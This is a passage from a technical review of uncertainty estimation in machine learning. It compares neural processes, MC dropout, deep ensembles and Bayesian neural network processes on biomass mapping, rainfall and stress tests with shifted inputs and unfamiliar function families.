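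The dropout network's typical error was 0.203 on the scaled logarithmic axis. If all its error bars were equally wide, a spread of 4.14 would mean a stated standard deviation of about 0.05. As a rough estimate, adding the missing noise as a constant term with a standard deviation of 0.197 would bring the spread to 1 without changing any prediction, and one could estimate that constant from the validation tiles. The result is therefore weak evidence about MC dropout as Gal and Ghahramani defined it.

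The two ensembles directly test the effect of the noise term, since both consist of five networks with the same architecture. Without a noise output, the standardised errors had a spread of 10.26. Training each network to also predict a noise variance reduced the spread to 1.76 and raised one-standard-deviation coverage from 41.8% to 71.4%. The change in spread somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because dividing an ordinary error by a tiny standard deviation gives an enormous value where the five networks agree almost exactly, and a few such points can dominate the result. This probably also explains why the ensemble without noise has a larger spread than MC dropout despite having better coverage.

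The dropout baseline has other weaknesses. Young and Keshav tested 60 settings each for the random forest and XGBoost, but only one for MC dropout. They describe the dropout network as having three hidden layers in one place and four in another. They also report different results for it, with an $R^2$ of 0.709 and a spread of 4.54 in the comparison with ensembles, but 0.735 and 4.14 elsewhere.

### How good is the neural process's calibration?

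Most of the neural process's errors are smaller than expected from its error bars, and a few are much larger. Of the errors, 79% fall within one standard deviation, compared with 68% for a Gaussian, and about 2% exceed three standard deviations, roughly seven times the Gaussian share. These two faults partly cancel, which brings the spread to 0.997, almost the ideal value of 1. The ensemble with a noise output has better coverage at one standard deviation, while the neural process has better coverage at two.

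Regression kriging matches the neural process on every calibration measure in the table, but its error bars probably have almost constant width. Kriging corrects a prediction using errors at nearby labelled points. The buffer removes the nearest points, and Young and Keshav chose its width to exceed the usual range of spatial correlation in biomass, so the correction should be close to zero and the error bar close to its maximum everywhere. Kriging also has almost the same $R^2$ as the random forest alone, which fits this explanation. Good average calibration on these tiles therefore does not show that a method can identify where prediction is harder.

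Young and Keshav offer separate evidence that the neural process can. Its errors were larger where its error bars were wider. In one tile, the average width of the error bars in blocks about a kilometre across had a correlation of 0.43 with the scarcity of laser spots. They attribute this to the attention mechanism, which could widen the error bars where context is sparse. But the quality filter also removes measurements under dense canopy, where biomass varies more and is harder to predict, so a model that responded only to the satellite images might show a similar correlation.

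Better tuning also narrows the gap to the tree methods. Young and Keshav list an XGBoost setting, with 1,000 rounds and trees of depth one, that reached an $R^2$ of 0.713 and a spread of 1.125, although they state that no setting combined an $R^2$ above 0.71 with a spread below 1.2. With 1,000 deep trees, the random forest's spread falls to 1.65, with 74.4% coverage. These figures are averages over five seeds. In a separate experiment, also with five seeds, the neural process had a spread of 1.03 and an $R^2$ of 0.722, only 0.004 above the most accurate XGBoost setting.

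That experiment also tested the neural process with parts removed. Without the latent variable, $R^2$ was 0.715 and the spread was 1.05. With the latent variable but without attention, $R^2$ was 0.699 and the spread was again 1.05. These differences are all within the variation between seeds, so neither part clearly accounts for the calibration.

### Four more regions

Young and Keshav trained new models for each of four other regions, with five seeds. Each cell gives $R^2$, the spread of the standardised errors, and the percentage coverage within one standard deviation.

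| Region | Neural process | XGBoost | Random forest | MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine, USA | 0.581 / 0.95 / 75.0 | 0.566 / 1.38 / 58.9 | 0.530 / 7.04 / 19.4 | 0.527 / 4.39 / 24.5 |
| South Tyrol, Italy | 0.632 / 1.05 / 69.6 | 0.623 / 1.45 / 57.8 | 0.566 / 4.65 / 24.3 | 0.616 / 4.09 / 23.8 |
| Hokkaido, Japan | 0.640 / 0.72 / 86.0 | 0.655 / 7.69 / 56.1 | 0.646 / 6.85 / 26.0 | 0.626 / 4.37 / 26.8 |
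| Tolima, Colombia | 0.583 / 1.08 / 70.8 | 0.598 / 1.41 / 56.7 | 0.551 / 3.86 / 24.4 | 0.554 / 3.95 / 27.5 |

The neural process is better calibrated than XGBoost in all four regions, although its error bars are too wide in Hokkaido. XGBoost's spread there is 7.69, but it varies widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 11.5. MC dropout's spread stays close to 4 in every region, as one would expect if the same component were missing each time. Young and Keshav did not test the deep ensembles outside Guaviare.

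The ranking by accuracy depends on the scale, and all the differences are small. On the logarithmic scale, the neural process is the most accurate in three of the five regions and XGBoost in two. In tonnes per hectare, the units a forester would use, the neural process has a larger root mean squared error than XGBoost in four of the five regions. It also has a larger error than MC dropout in four.

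### Labels inside the test tile

The context points appear to come from inside the test tile, since the buffer leaves no labelled spots in the adjacent tiles and the training context always comes from the same tile as the targets. If so, the neural process conditions on several hundred measurements from the tile it is mapping, while the baselines have none. One of those baselines, simple interpolation between GEDI measurements, had an $R^2$ of −0.23, worse than predicting the average, which would be surprising if it had used measurements a few hundred metres from each target.

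The additional labels seem to have improved accuracy very little, since XGBoost, which did not use them, came within 0.01 of the neural process's $R^2$. The satellite images apparently contain most of the information that nearby measurements could add.

It is harder to tell whether the labels improved calibration. Young and Keshav argue that comparison with the ensemble with a noise output isolates the effect of context, because both methods learn a noise variance with the same kind of loss. However, the ensemble differs from the neural process in architecture as well as in having no labels from the test tile. A more direct test would be to shuffle the context labels given to the trained neural process and check whether its calibration gets worse. Another would be to give the ensemble the average and scatter of the nearest labelled spots as extra inputs. Regardless of whether the labels helped,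 the neural process was about ten times faster to train than the ensemble (146 seconds against 1,435).

### A missing year and disturbed forest

GEDI was out of operation from March 2023 to April 2024, which left a gap in time as well as in space. In *Neural Processes Maintain Calibrated Biomass Estimates Across Spatiotemporal Gaps and Disturbance*, Young and Keshav (2026) tested whether a neural process could fill such a gap. They trained on data from 2019, 2020, 2022 and 2023 and predicted biomass in 2021, again in test tiles with a buffer around them. The model received the date as an extra input, and its context points came only from the other four years. The satellite summaries came from 2021, so all methods had images of the forest from that year.

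They also measured how far each tile's biomass in 2021 fell below its average in the other years, and called a tile disturbed if the drop exceeded 30%. The table gives $R^2$ and the spread of standardised errors. The figures for all tiles are averages over ten seeds, while those for disturbed tiles combine the predictions from all ten seeds.

| Region and tiles | Neural process | XGBoost | Quantile random forest |
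|---|---|---|---|
| Guaviare, all | 0.75 / 1.19 | 0.70 / 5.67 | 0.66 / 1.32 |
| Guaviare, disturbed | 0.75 / 0.94 | 0.66 / 13.03 | 0.64 / 1.07 |
| Queensland, Australia, all | 0.50 / 1.01 | 0.49 / 1.32 | 0.43 / 1.08 |
| Queensland, disturbed | 0.38 / 0.92 | 0.39 / 1.11 | 0.30 / 0.97 |
| Ucayali, Peru, all | 0.42 / 0.92 | 0.39 / 1.34 | 0.32 / 1.15 |
| Ucayali, disturbed | 0.20 / 1.32 | 0.09 / 1.70 | −0.17 / 1.40 |

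In Guaviare and Ucayali, the neural process's lead in accuracy over XGBoost is larger in disturbed forest than in stable forest. The lead disappears in Queensland, a dry region with little biomass. The quantile random forest is about as well calibrated as the neural process in the disturbed tiles of Guaviare and Queensland. Over all of Guaviare, XGBoost's coverage within one standard deviation was 70.6%, closer to the ideal than the neural process's 77.2%, so XGBoost's very large spreads again reflect a minority of points.

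Disturbed forest in Ucayali is the hardest case. The neural process's standardised errors there average −0.46, so it overestimates biomass by almost half a predicted standard deviation on average. The standard deviation of these errors is 1.32, but their root mean square, which includes the bias, is 1.40. The other two methods have about twice as much bias. Even the best of the three would therefore tend to underestimate the carbon loss of a whole district.

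The neural process may also benefit from labels that the other models lacked. If its context includes measurements of the same tile from 2022 and 2023, it contains evidence of the clearing collected after the event. Using such measurements is reasonable for reconstructing the 2023–24 gap, because GEDI has since resumed, but they would not be available to someone estimating this year's losses. The follow-up does not include MC dropout or a deep ensemble, so it adds nothing to the comparison with those methods.

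### A neural process made from a Bayesian network

Neither biomass study includes a variational network. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) tests one on a regression problem from fluid dynamics, in which the models learn a single function from plentiful data. The variational network and MC dropout had almost the same error, and a deep ensemble had roughly half as much. An exact Gaussian process had a lower error than the ensemble by a factor of 21, but an approximate Gaussian process did worse than all the networks. The method used to compute the posterior can evidently matter as much as the choice between a network and a Gaussian process.

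Rochussen and Fortuin separated the effect of the prior from that of the inference method in Bayesian neural networks. Their model, the Bayesian neural network process (BNNP), is a neural process whose latent variable consists of all the weights of its decoder network. It learns the prior over these weights by training on many related datasets.

The difficulty is to get from a context set to a distribution over weights in one pass. For the last layer, this is Bayesian linear regression, which has an exact solution once the earlier weights are fixed, because the layer's inputs and outputs are both known. Hidden layers have no observed outputs, so the BNNP invents some:

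1. For each layer, a separate inference network reads each context pair $(x_n, y_n)$ and proposes an output for every unit in the layer, called a pseudo-observation, together with a noise variance.
2. Bayesian linear regression combines these with the prior and gives a Gaussian posterior for the layer's weights.
3. The model draws weights from this posterior and uses them to compute the inputs to the next layer.
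4. It repeats the procedure up to the last layer, where it uses the real outputs.

Let $\Phi$ hold the inputs to a layer, with one row per context point. For the weights of one unit, let the prior have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, let $\hat y$ be the pseudo-observations, and let $\Lambda$ be a diagonal matrix of one over their noise variances. The posterior covariance and mean are

$$S = \big(\Sigma^{-1} + \Phi^\top\Lambda\,\Phi\big)^{-1}, \qquad m = S\,\big(\Sigma^{-1}\mu + \Phi^\top\Lambda\,\hat y\big).$$

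For example, a model might have a single weight with a standard normal prior and two context points. The first point has input 1, pseudo-observation 1 and noise variance 0.25. The second has input 2, pseudo-observation 1 and noise variance 1. The weight's posterior precision is $1 + 1/0.25 + 4/1 = 9$, so its posterior standard deviation is 0.33. Its posterior mean is $(4 + 2)/9 = 0.67$.

This rule gives more influence to points with low noise, as does the Bayesian aggregation of Volpp and colleagues. Each layer's posterior also depends on the weights drawn for the layers before it, so the BNNP can represent correlations between layers, which a mean-field posterior cannot. Processing the context points in batches saves memory and leaves the posterior unchanged. Most of the computation goes into inverting a matrix for every unit, so doubling the width of all the layers requires about 16 times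 as much.

### Training the prior and the inference together

The training objective for each task has two parts. With context set $C$, targets $T$ and $K$ draws $\theta_k$ from $q(\theta \mid C)$, it is

$$\log\Big[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K p(y_T \mid x_T, \theta_k)\Big] + \mathrm{ELBO}(C).$$

The first part is the direct likelihood objective for latent neural processes and rewards good predictions. The second part, the ELBO, rewards both an accurate posterior and a prior that makes the observed datasets likely. Rochussen and Fortuin found both parts necessary in practice. With the ELBO alone, models trained on sawtooth and step functions tended to stay close to the initial prior. With the predictive part alone, the model either described the data badly or became numerically unstable. They used between 8 and 32 draws.

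Gaussian priors over weights were more flexible than one might expect. After training, functions drawn from the prior looked almost the same as the real sawtooth curves, step functions and simulated heartbeats, and many samples from the prior trained on MNIST were recognisable digits.

### How close each method comes to the true posterior

To test the inference alone, Rochussen and Fortuin generated a small dataset from a network with two hidden layers of 20 units and weights drawn from the prior. Every method used this network and prior, so none could fail because of a wrong prior. They estimated $\log p(D)$ from ten million draws of the weights and subtracted each method's ELBO to get the KL divergence between its posterior and the true one.

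The BNNP came close to the true posterior. Mean-field inference did much worse, and so did Gaussian posteriors with correlations within units, within layers or across the whole network. The gap widened as the assumed noise became smaller. For these methods, the ELBO was highest at a noise level above the true one, so using it to choose the noise level would attribute too much of the variation to noise in the data.

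The failure of the fully correlated Gaussian is surprising because the mean-field posterior is a special case of it, so its best setting cannot be worse. Optimisation is one likely cause, since the Gaussian has about 100,000 covariances to learn for this small network, and Rochussen and Fortuin mention that it was hard to train. They also suggest that a single Gaussian fits the true posterior poorly because the posterior has many equivalent peaks, which arise because swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves the function unchanged. In the BNNP, the pseudo-observations assign each unit a role, which may avoid this problem.

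The gaps at the lowest noise levels are less certain. Few random networks pass within 0.01 of every data point, so an estimate of $\log p(D)$ from even ten million draws may be too low, which would make all the methods look closer to the true posterior than they are.

### A better prior does not replace good inference

Rochussen and Fortuin next tested two priors with each of six inference methods. The first prior was the standard one, with independent Gaussian weights, and the second came from a trained BNNP. The methods were mean-field inference, the BNNP's layer-by-layer inference, a related method that uses a small set of learned pseudo-inputs, two sampling methods including HMC, and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that ordinary training passes through near its end. They applied all twelve combinations to curves from a Gaussian process, step functions, sawtooth curves and rainfall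 maps, with 16 test datasets of each kind.

The learned prior almost always improved both the log-likelihood and the average error, but the methods still differed considerably when using it. Rochussen and Fortuin conclude that accurate inference matters even with a good prior.

Some of the remaining differences may come from the setup. The BNNP learned the prior together with its own inference networks, which could favour priors that suit layer-by-layer inference. With the learned prior for step functions, HMC also needed smaller steps but took no more of them, so it explored less. Every method used a fixed noise standard deviation of 0.05, even for rainfall, where the right value is unknown. The ranking of the methods is therefore less certain than the benefit of the learned prior, which appeared with nearly every method.

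### Rainfall with Switzerland withheld

The rainfall maps show how a learned prior affects predictions in a region with no context points. The data cover central Europe from 2010 to 2019 in 12-hour steps, and each step is one task with 3,500 grid points. The inputs are longitude, latitude and air temperature. In the test tasks, Rochussen and Fortuin took all the context points from outside Switzerland, so predictions inside the country depended heavily on the prior. In their example, the BNNP's uncertainty rose over Switzerland, as it should.

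Rainfall maps drawn from the learned prior had large dry areas and almost no negative values, like real ones. Maps from the standard prior included negative rainfall and followed the temperature differences of the Alps too closely.

But the gap existed only in the test tasks. The roughly 7,300 training maps included Switzerland, so the prior could learn how rain usually falls there. The 16 test maps were also selected at random from the same ten years, so most have a training map from 12 hours earlier or later. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can fill a gap in a region covered by its training data, not whether it can predict rainfall in a country without any records.

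### Two training tasks are too few

Most neural processes need many training tasks because the same parameters encode both the prior and how the model uses a context set. The BNNP separates the two, so users can fix part of the prior at standard values and train the rest. Rochussen and Fortuin tested this on two problems with very few tasks.

In the first problem, the models predicted the age of abalones, a kind of sea snail, from seven measurements of size and weight. The two training tasks were 1,528 males and 1,307 females. The test task was 1,342 infants, a quarter of which formed the context set. In the second problem, the models used gene activity to predict how specialised mouse bone-marrow cells were. This problem had ten training tasks, with between 9 and 373 cells each.

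The best model in both cases was a BNNP with a partly trainable prior, with 80% of the prior trainable for the abalones and 50% for the cells. On the abalones, the fully flexible models, including a latent neural process, a transformer neural process and the BNNP with a fully trainable prior, clearly overfitted. Two examples of a task family are not enough to distinguish what all its members share from what these two share by chance.

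These results don't establish which fraction to use. Rochussen and Fortuin compared the fractions on the test task, and someone with only two training tasks has no spare task for choosing one. Each problem also had only one test task, so the four repeated runs measure variation in training but not between tasks.

The biomass models also had few tasks, since the buffer leaves, by a rough count, 40 training tiles in Guaviare. The neural process may have avoided overfitting because the relation between satellite images and biomass is similar in every tile, so the network can store most of it in its weights and use the context only for small corrections.

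### When the context is a fair advantage

The two sets of experiments gave the neural process different kinds of extra information. The table lists which labels each method could use, assuming the biomass context came from the test tile.

| Experiment and method | Labels from the test task | Labels from other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Biomass, neural process | Yes | Yes |
| Biomass, rivals | No | Yes |
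| Abalones and cells, neural processes | Yes | Yes |
| Abalones and cells, variational networks with standard priors | Yes | No |
| Rainfall, learned prior | Yes | Yes, through the prior |
| Rainfall, standard prior | Yes | No |

The rainfall experiment was designed to measure how much a prior from other maps helps, so the difference in training data is deliberate. The abalone experiment did not include an ordinary ensemble trained on the males, females and labelled infants together, which would have used the same data as the neural processes. Without that comparison, one cannot tell how much of the benefit comes from the neural process and how much from the additional animals.

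For biomass, the answer depends on where the map will be used. GEDI has measured almost every tile in these regions, and a neural process has the advantage of using new measurements without retraining. But a mapmaker with those measurements would also train XGBoost or an ensemble on them. A fair test for mapping these regions would withhold scattered spots or whole laser tracks and let every method use the rest. The buffered test, by contrast, represents a forest without measurements, where the neural process would have an empty or distant context set.

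## Stress tests with shifted inputs and unfamiliar tasks

A graded test applies the same change to the inputs at increasing strength, which shows whether a model's confidence falls as fast as its accuracy. A single shifted dataset measures performance at only one distance from the training data. Researchers have run graded tests on variational networks, MC dropout and ensembles. Neural processes should also be tested on functions from a family that their training tasks did not include.

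### Raising the severity step by step

The tester first uses clean data to fix the weights, the dropout rate or the weight on the KL term, the number of draws and any recalibration. They then corrupt the same test inputs at several severities, usually five, and plot accuracy, NLL and ECE against severity.

Temperature scaling, the usual recalibration method, divides a classifier's raw scores $z$ by a constant $T$ before converting them to probabilities, $q = \mathrm{softmax}(z/T)$. The constant is the value that minimizes NLL on clean validation data, and dividing by it doesn't change the predicted class. Suppose that in a two-class problem the higher score always exceeds the other by 4, which gives 98% confidence, but only 88% of predictions are right. Setting $T = 2$ halves the gap and lowers the confidence to 88%. If a corruption then reduces accuracy to 60% while the raw scores still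 differ by 4, the recalibrated confidence remains 88%. Matching the new accuracy would require a $T$ of about 10, which can't be determined from the clean data.

Each curve can be misleading on its own. For example, the ECE of evidential deep learning stayed steady on corrupted photographs while its errors more than doubled. A fourth curve, average confidence minus accuracy, is useful because it distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence.

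Stress tests should corrupt inputs at the stage where corruption would occur in practice. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) corrupt raw satellite images and then normalise them with statistics from the training set, as a deployed system would. At their highest cloud severity, clouds cover the whole image and average accuracy is only 15%. When an image retains no information about its label, the right prediction is the class frequencies, so the highest severity tests whether a model reports high uncertainty when its input is uninformative.

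### The 2019 benchmark

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is the founding study of this kind. It applied 16 corruptions, such as blur and noise, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at five severities each, producing 80 shifted test sets per dataset. Other experiments used rotated and shifted images of digits, newsgroup posts, advertising data and bacterial DNA. Except on ImageNet, an automatic search tuned every method for log-likelihood on validation data. The ensembles had ten members.

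The table summarises the 80 shifted test sets. A quarter of them had an ECE above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10: Brier, median | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile | ImageNet: Brier, median | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.425 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.733 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.726 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
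| MC dropout | 0.349 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.754 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| MC dropout, last layer only | 0.416 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.723 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Variational network | 0.363 | 0.064 | 0.187 | not run | not run | not run |
| Variational, last layer only | 0.431 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.766 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.299 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.667 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

At low severities most methods were about equally well calibrated, but as severity rose the ensemble was better calibrated than the others. Its extra parameters do not explain this advantage, because plain and dropout networks with twice as many filters did no better under medium or strong corruption. An ensemble of five members gave most of the benefit.

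Ovadia and colleagues conclude that, as the shift grows, temperature scaling falls well behind methods that represent model uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, their results clearly support this only for the ensemble. In the upper quartile, temperature scaling had an ECE of 0.180, about the same as MC dropout and the variational network, though those two had better Brier scores. On ImageNet, the order depends on the measure, since MC dropout had a much lower ECE than the plain network but a worse Brier score.

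Ovadia and colleagues altered the variational network to make it train on CIFAR-10, so it was not an exact counterpart of the others. They gave random weights to only one layer in each residual branch, removed batch normalisation and changed the activation function. On MNIST, the variational network had the lowest accuracy on the original test set but by far the best Brier score under strong shift. This ranking did not hold on the other datasets, so a result on MNIST alone is weak evidence about a method.

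In the advertising data, the task was to predict clicks, and the shift replaced a growing share of the category labels with random ones. The ensemble had the best Brier score until about 60% of the labels were random, after which MC dropout overtook it. Temperature scaling made the median Brier score slightly worse than no recalibration (0.391 against 0.385). The variational network failed, with a Brier score of 0.512 and an ECE of 0.254 at every quartile. A model would get the same scores by always predicting "no click" with near certainty when about a quarter of the cases are clicks.

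### Natural shifts and pretrained networks

Blur and noise are convenient because researchers can increase them gradually, but they may not resemble the changes that occur in real use. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as a new mammography scanner, a different way of staining tissue, or wildlife cameras in new places. The study did not cover Bayesian networks, so it updates the 2019 results only for ensembles and recalibration.

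Networks that started from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data, were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, regardless of the recalibration method. Averaging the predictions of three networks improved calibration further. Each ensemble's members were chosen at random from models with different architectures, so they may have been more varied than those of a standard deep ensemble.

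Recalibrating each ensemble member before averaging gave a lower ECE under shift, while recalibrating the average often gave a lower ECE on familiar data. A likely reason is that averaging calibrated members flattens their probabilities while accuracy rises, which leaves the ensemble underconfident on clean data. Fitting a temperature to the average corrects this, but it also raises confidence on shifted data, where lower confidence helps calibration.

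For single networks, calibration under shift improved most when Roschewitz and colleagues added unrelated images to the data used for recalibration. They used photographs of textures, about one for every ten familiar images. The textures helped even on medical scans, and with them ordinary temperature scaling did at least as well as a newer method designed for shift. However, adding textures often made calibration on familiar data worse. It presumably works by lowering confidence in general, which would also explain why it tended to hurt ensembles.

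Changing the training loss can have a similar effect to recalibration. Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the true class with a slightly lower value, and entropy regularisation rewards flatter predictions. Using both roughly halved the ECE under shift on two of the photograph collections. A comparison of uncertainty methods should therefore use the same loss for all of them, since a gain this large could otherwise be mistaken for better Bayesian inference.

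### Frozen encoders under cloud

Lehmann and colleagues tested the opposite approach in current practice, which keeps a pretrained network fixed and trains only a linear classifier on its output. They compared 16 pretrained networks on four collections of satellite and aerial images. Half of the networks had been pretrained on that kind of image.

Average accuracy was 84% on clean images. At severity 3, it was 66% with motion blur, 34% with cloud and 15% with sensor noise. Confidence did not fall as much as accuracy. Encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images had an average ECE of 0.034 on clean images and 0.400 at cloud severity 3. Encoders pretrained on everyday photographs averaged 0.241 at the same cloud severity. The two groups also differ in architecture and size, so the gap may not come from the pretraining images.

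Fitting a temperature to 400 clean images changed the first figure from 0.400 to 0.403. Ensembles helped a little at moderate severity. For one encoder, the ensemble lowered the ECE by 0.026 at severity 3 but raised it by 0.027 at severity 5. Replacing the linear classifier with an approximate Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the ECE on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

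This is a weak test of ensembles because the five members shared one frozen encoder and differed only in their linear classifiers. Fitting a linear classifier with log loss is a convex problem, so different initializations lead to nearly the same predictions. If the encoder maps a cloudy forest to the features of a lake, all five members will classify it as a lake. The failure shows that an ensemble of final layers cannot correct an encoder's mistakes, but it doesn't show how an ensemble of whole networks would perform.

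The study also tested whether the ranking of its 16 encoders on clean data predicts their ranking under shift. It used Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of the 120 encoder pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. For accuracy, $\tau$ between clean images and cloud severity 3 was 0.39, so about 83 pairs kept their order. For ECE it was 0.07, or about 64 pairs, close to the 60 expected by chance. Choosing the best-calibrated encoder on clean data is therefore little better than choosing at random. The ECE rankings at severities 3 and 5 agreed much more closely ($\tau = 0.72$), so even a moderate corruption test gives useful information about calibration under severe corruption.

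A common safeguard is to pass the least confident predictions to a person. On clean data, removing the least confident 10% raised the accuracy of the rest. As cloud and sensor noise became more severe, this gain shrank towards zero because many wrong predictions had high confidence.

### Viruses and missing cell types

The genomics comparison by Saran and colleagues is the most recent of these studies to test all three single-task methods. They trained models to predict which of three human proteins bind to a piece of RNA, then applied the models to eight coronavirus genomes.

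| | Variational network | MC dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median spread, human test data | 0.0004 | 0.00001 | 0.002 |
| Median spread, virus data | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| AUROC for detecting virus data | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Virus pieces flagged (%) | 35 | 41 | 26 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the predicted class's probability across draws or members. The last row counts virus pieces whose spread exceeds that of 95% of the human ones. Saran and colleagues emphasise that the variational network's spread had the largest absolute increase. On the logarithmic scale they use for their other experiments, MC dropout's spread rose the most, by a factor of about 12,000, compared with 425 for the variational network. MC dropout also had the highest AUROC. No binding labels exist for the viruses, so nobody knows whether any of the three methods was calibrated on them.

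The variational network's advantage is clearer for class imbalance. In a task with four types of bone-marrow cell, Saran and colleagues cut the training examples of one type from 2,673 to 587. For predictions of that type, the spread rose by a factor of nearly 50 in the variational network and 2.3 in the ensemble, but did not rise in MC dropout. MC dropout already had a median spread of 0.14 or more on these cells, although it classified at least 98% of them correctly. In the protein task, making two of the three classes much larger made the ensemble more confident about all three, including the one that was now relatively rare.

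A third experiment swapped half the labels between two of six classes. With every method, the spread rose most for those two classes. But swapping labels adds data uncertainty, so a correct posterior would put the two class probabilities near one half, and its spread could stay small. The spread probably rose because the networks had partly memorised the wrong labels. This increase can help locate bad labels, but it is not good evidence that the spread measures model uncertainty.

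### How a learned prior becomes confidently wrong

For a neural process, the more distinctive risk is an unfamiliar function. Suppose every training task is a line through the origin, $y = ax$, where $a$ has a standard normal distribution and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. An ideal neural process would learn to do Bayesian linear regression. Now suppose the test task is the parabola $y = x^2$, and the context set has ten points at $x = 1$, all with outputs near 1. The model infers a slope of about 1 and predicts 3 at $x = 3$, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The true value is 9, more than 40 standard deviations away. More observations at $x = 1$ would narrow the error bar without correcting the prediction.

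In that case nothing in the context contradicts the line. But suppose the context points are $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 4)$. The best line has a slope of 1.8 and misses them by 8 and 4 noise standard deviations, so clearly no line fits. The posterior can still only choose among lines, because the prior gives probability only to lines. Bayes' rule therefore predicts 5.4 at $x = 3$, with a standard deviation of 0.17, because the posterior variance in this model depends only on where the inputs are.

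A neural process is flexible enough to learn to widen its error bars when the context looks odd, but its training tasks never contained such a context, so the training loss never rewarded this. Its predictions there depend on how the network happens to extrapolate. Adding a few parabolas to the training tasks would give the model an alternative to a line, but would make it slightly less confident on lines.

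### Changing the function family at test time

*Bootstrapping Neural Processes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tests models on unfamiliar tasks after training them all on smooth curves drawn from a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel. The test tasks were rougher curves from a Matérn kernel, repeating curves from a periodic kernel, and the original smooth curves with added noise from a Student's $t$ distribution, which occasionally produces very large errors. The table gives the average log-likelihood at the target points, where higher is better. The ensembles combine five conditional neural processes, and the bootstrapped versions use the method the study proposes.

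| Model | Familiar curves | Matérn | Periodic | Heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional neural process | 0.45 | 0.21 | −1.75 | −1.53 |
| Latent neural process | 0.42 | 0.20 | −1.34 | −0.79 |
| Ensemble | 0.52 | 0.31 | −1.38 | −1.13 |
| Bootstrapped | 0.53 | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.63 |
| Attentive, no latent variable | 0.84 | 0.65 | −5.90 | −2.24 |
| Attentive, latent | 0.84 | 0.66 | −4.36 | −1.78 |
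| Attentive, ensemble | 0.85 | 0.67 | −4.60 | −1.99 |
| Attentive, bootstrapped | 0.85 | 0.67 | −3.28 | −1.72 |

All the models predicted the Matérn curves adequately, which look much like the training curves at short range. They failed on periodic curves, which have mean zero and, with the study's settings, an average variance of about 0.37. A predictor that ignored the context and always gave a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.6 would score about −0.9, better than any of the eight neural processes, which had observed part of each curve.

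The four attentive models are the best on curves from the training family and the worst on periodic ones. Attention lets a model use nearby points more precisely, but that precision makes it overconfident when the curves come from a family it wasn't trained on. Someone choosing a neural process by its score on held-out tasks from the training family would pick one of these models.

Part of the drop may reflect harder data, since rough or noisy curves are less predictable for any model. Scores for a Gaussian process with the correct kernel would show how much, but the study doesn't report them.

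Scores fell less on images. Models trained to complete handwritten digits also did fairly well on 37 unseen classes of character, with the latent attentive version falling from 0.99 to 0.89. Letters and digits consist of similar strokes, so the new classes may hardly count as a new family. As in the tests of the Distance-informed Neural Process, models trained on simulated populations did much worse on the hare and lynx records. The latent attentive version fell from 1.83 to −7.81, and the plain conditional model fell from −0.14 to −3.01.

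### Resampling the context

The bootstrapped neural process tries to notice when the context does not fit. It makes several artificial versions of the context set and averages the predictions from all of them. For each version:

1. It draws context points with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of them when the set is large.
2. From these it predicts every original context point, with mean $\hat\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma_i$, and computes the standardised errors $\epsilon_i = (y_i - \hat\mu_i)/\hat\sigma_i$.
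3. It draws new errors $\tilde\epsilon_i$ from this collection with replacement and builds artificial labels $\tilde y_i = \hat\mu_i + \hat\sigma_i\tilde\epsilon_i$.
4. It encodes the artificial context and passes it to the decoder together with the encoding of the real one.

On a familiar curve the standardised errors are small, so the artificial contexts are nearly alike. On an unfamiliar curve, a model that predicts a standard deviation of 0.1 might miss by 0.5. The standardised errors are then around 5, so the artificial labels move by about 0.5 and the resulting predictions disagree. The resampling has to be part of training, because when Lee and colleagues added it afterwards to an ordinary conditional model, accuracy fell even on familiar curves.

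The first step mattered most for attentive models. Without it, the score on periodic curves fell from −3.43 to −4.51. An attentive model can nearly copy the labels it is given, so its errors appear mainly at points it was not given. This also limits the method. In the earlier example with ten context points at $x = 1$, every artificial context would still agree with the line.

*Supplementary Material for Bootstrapping Neural Processes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports a calibration error, the sum of squared gaps between stated and observed frequencies. Compared with the latent attentive version, bootstrapping reduced this error from 0.402 to 0.226 on periodic curves but raised it from 0.144 to 0.264 on familiar curves, because the error bars were too wide. The attentive model without a latent variable scored almost the same as the bootstrapped one, with 0.251 on periodic curves and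 0.276 on familiar ones. The measure also evaluates the error bars of each draw separately and then averages, so it ignores disagreement between draws, which a latent variable and the bootstrap are meant to provide. The log-likelihoods are therefore better evidence for bootstrapping than these calibration errors.

Bootstrapping only partly reduces the damage, since the constant predictor still outperforms the bootstrapped model on periodic curves. On the hare and lynx records, the bootstrapped attentive model scored −5.47 and an ordinary ensemble of five attentive models scored −5.44. The ensemble has five times as many parameters, but it needs no change to the training procedure.

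### A prior that depends on the test input

To let a strange test input change the distribution over weights, Slavutsky and Blei propose a method called VIDS, whose prior depends on the training inputs and the new input $x_*$. For a two-class problem, if $\pi_i$ is the probability that weights $\theta$ give to the first class at input $i$, the prior is

$$p(\theta \mid x_{1:N}, x_*) \propto \pi_*(1-\pi_*)\prod_{i=1}^N \pi_i(1-\pi_i).$$

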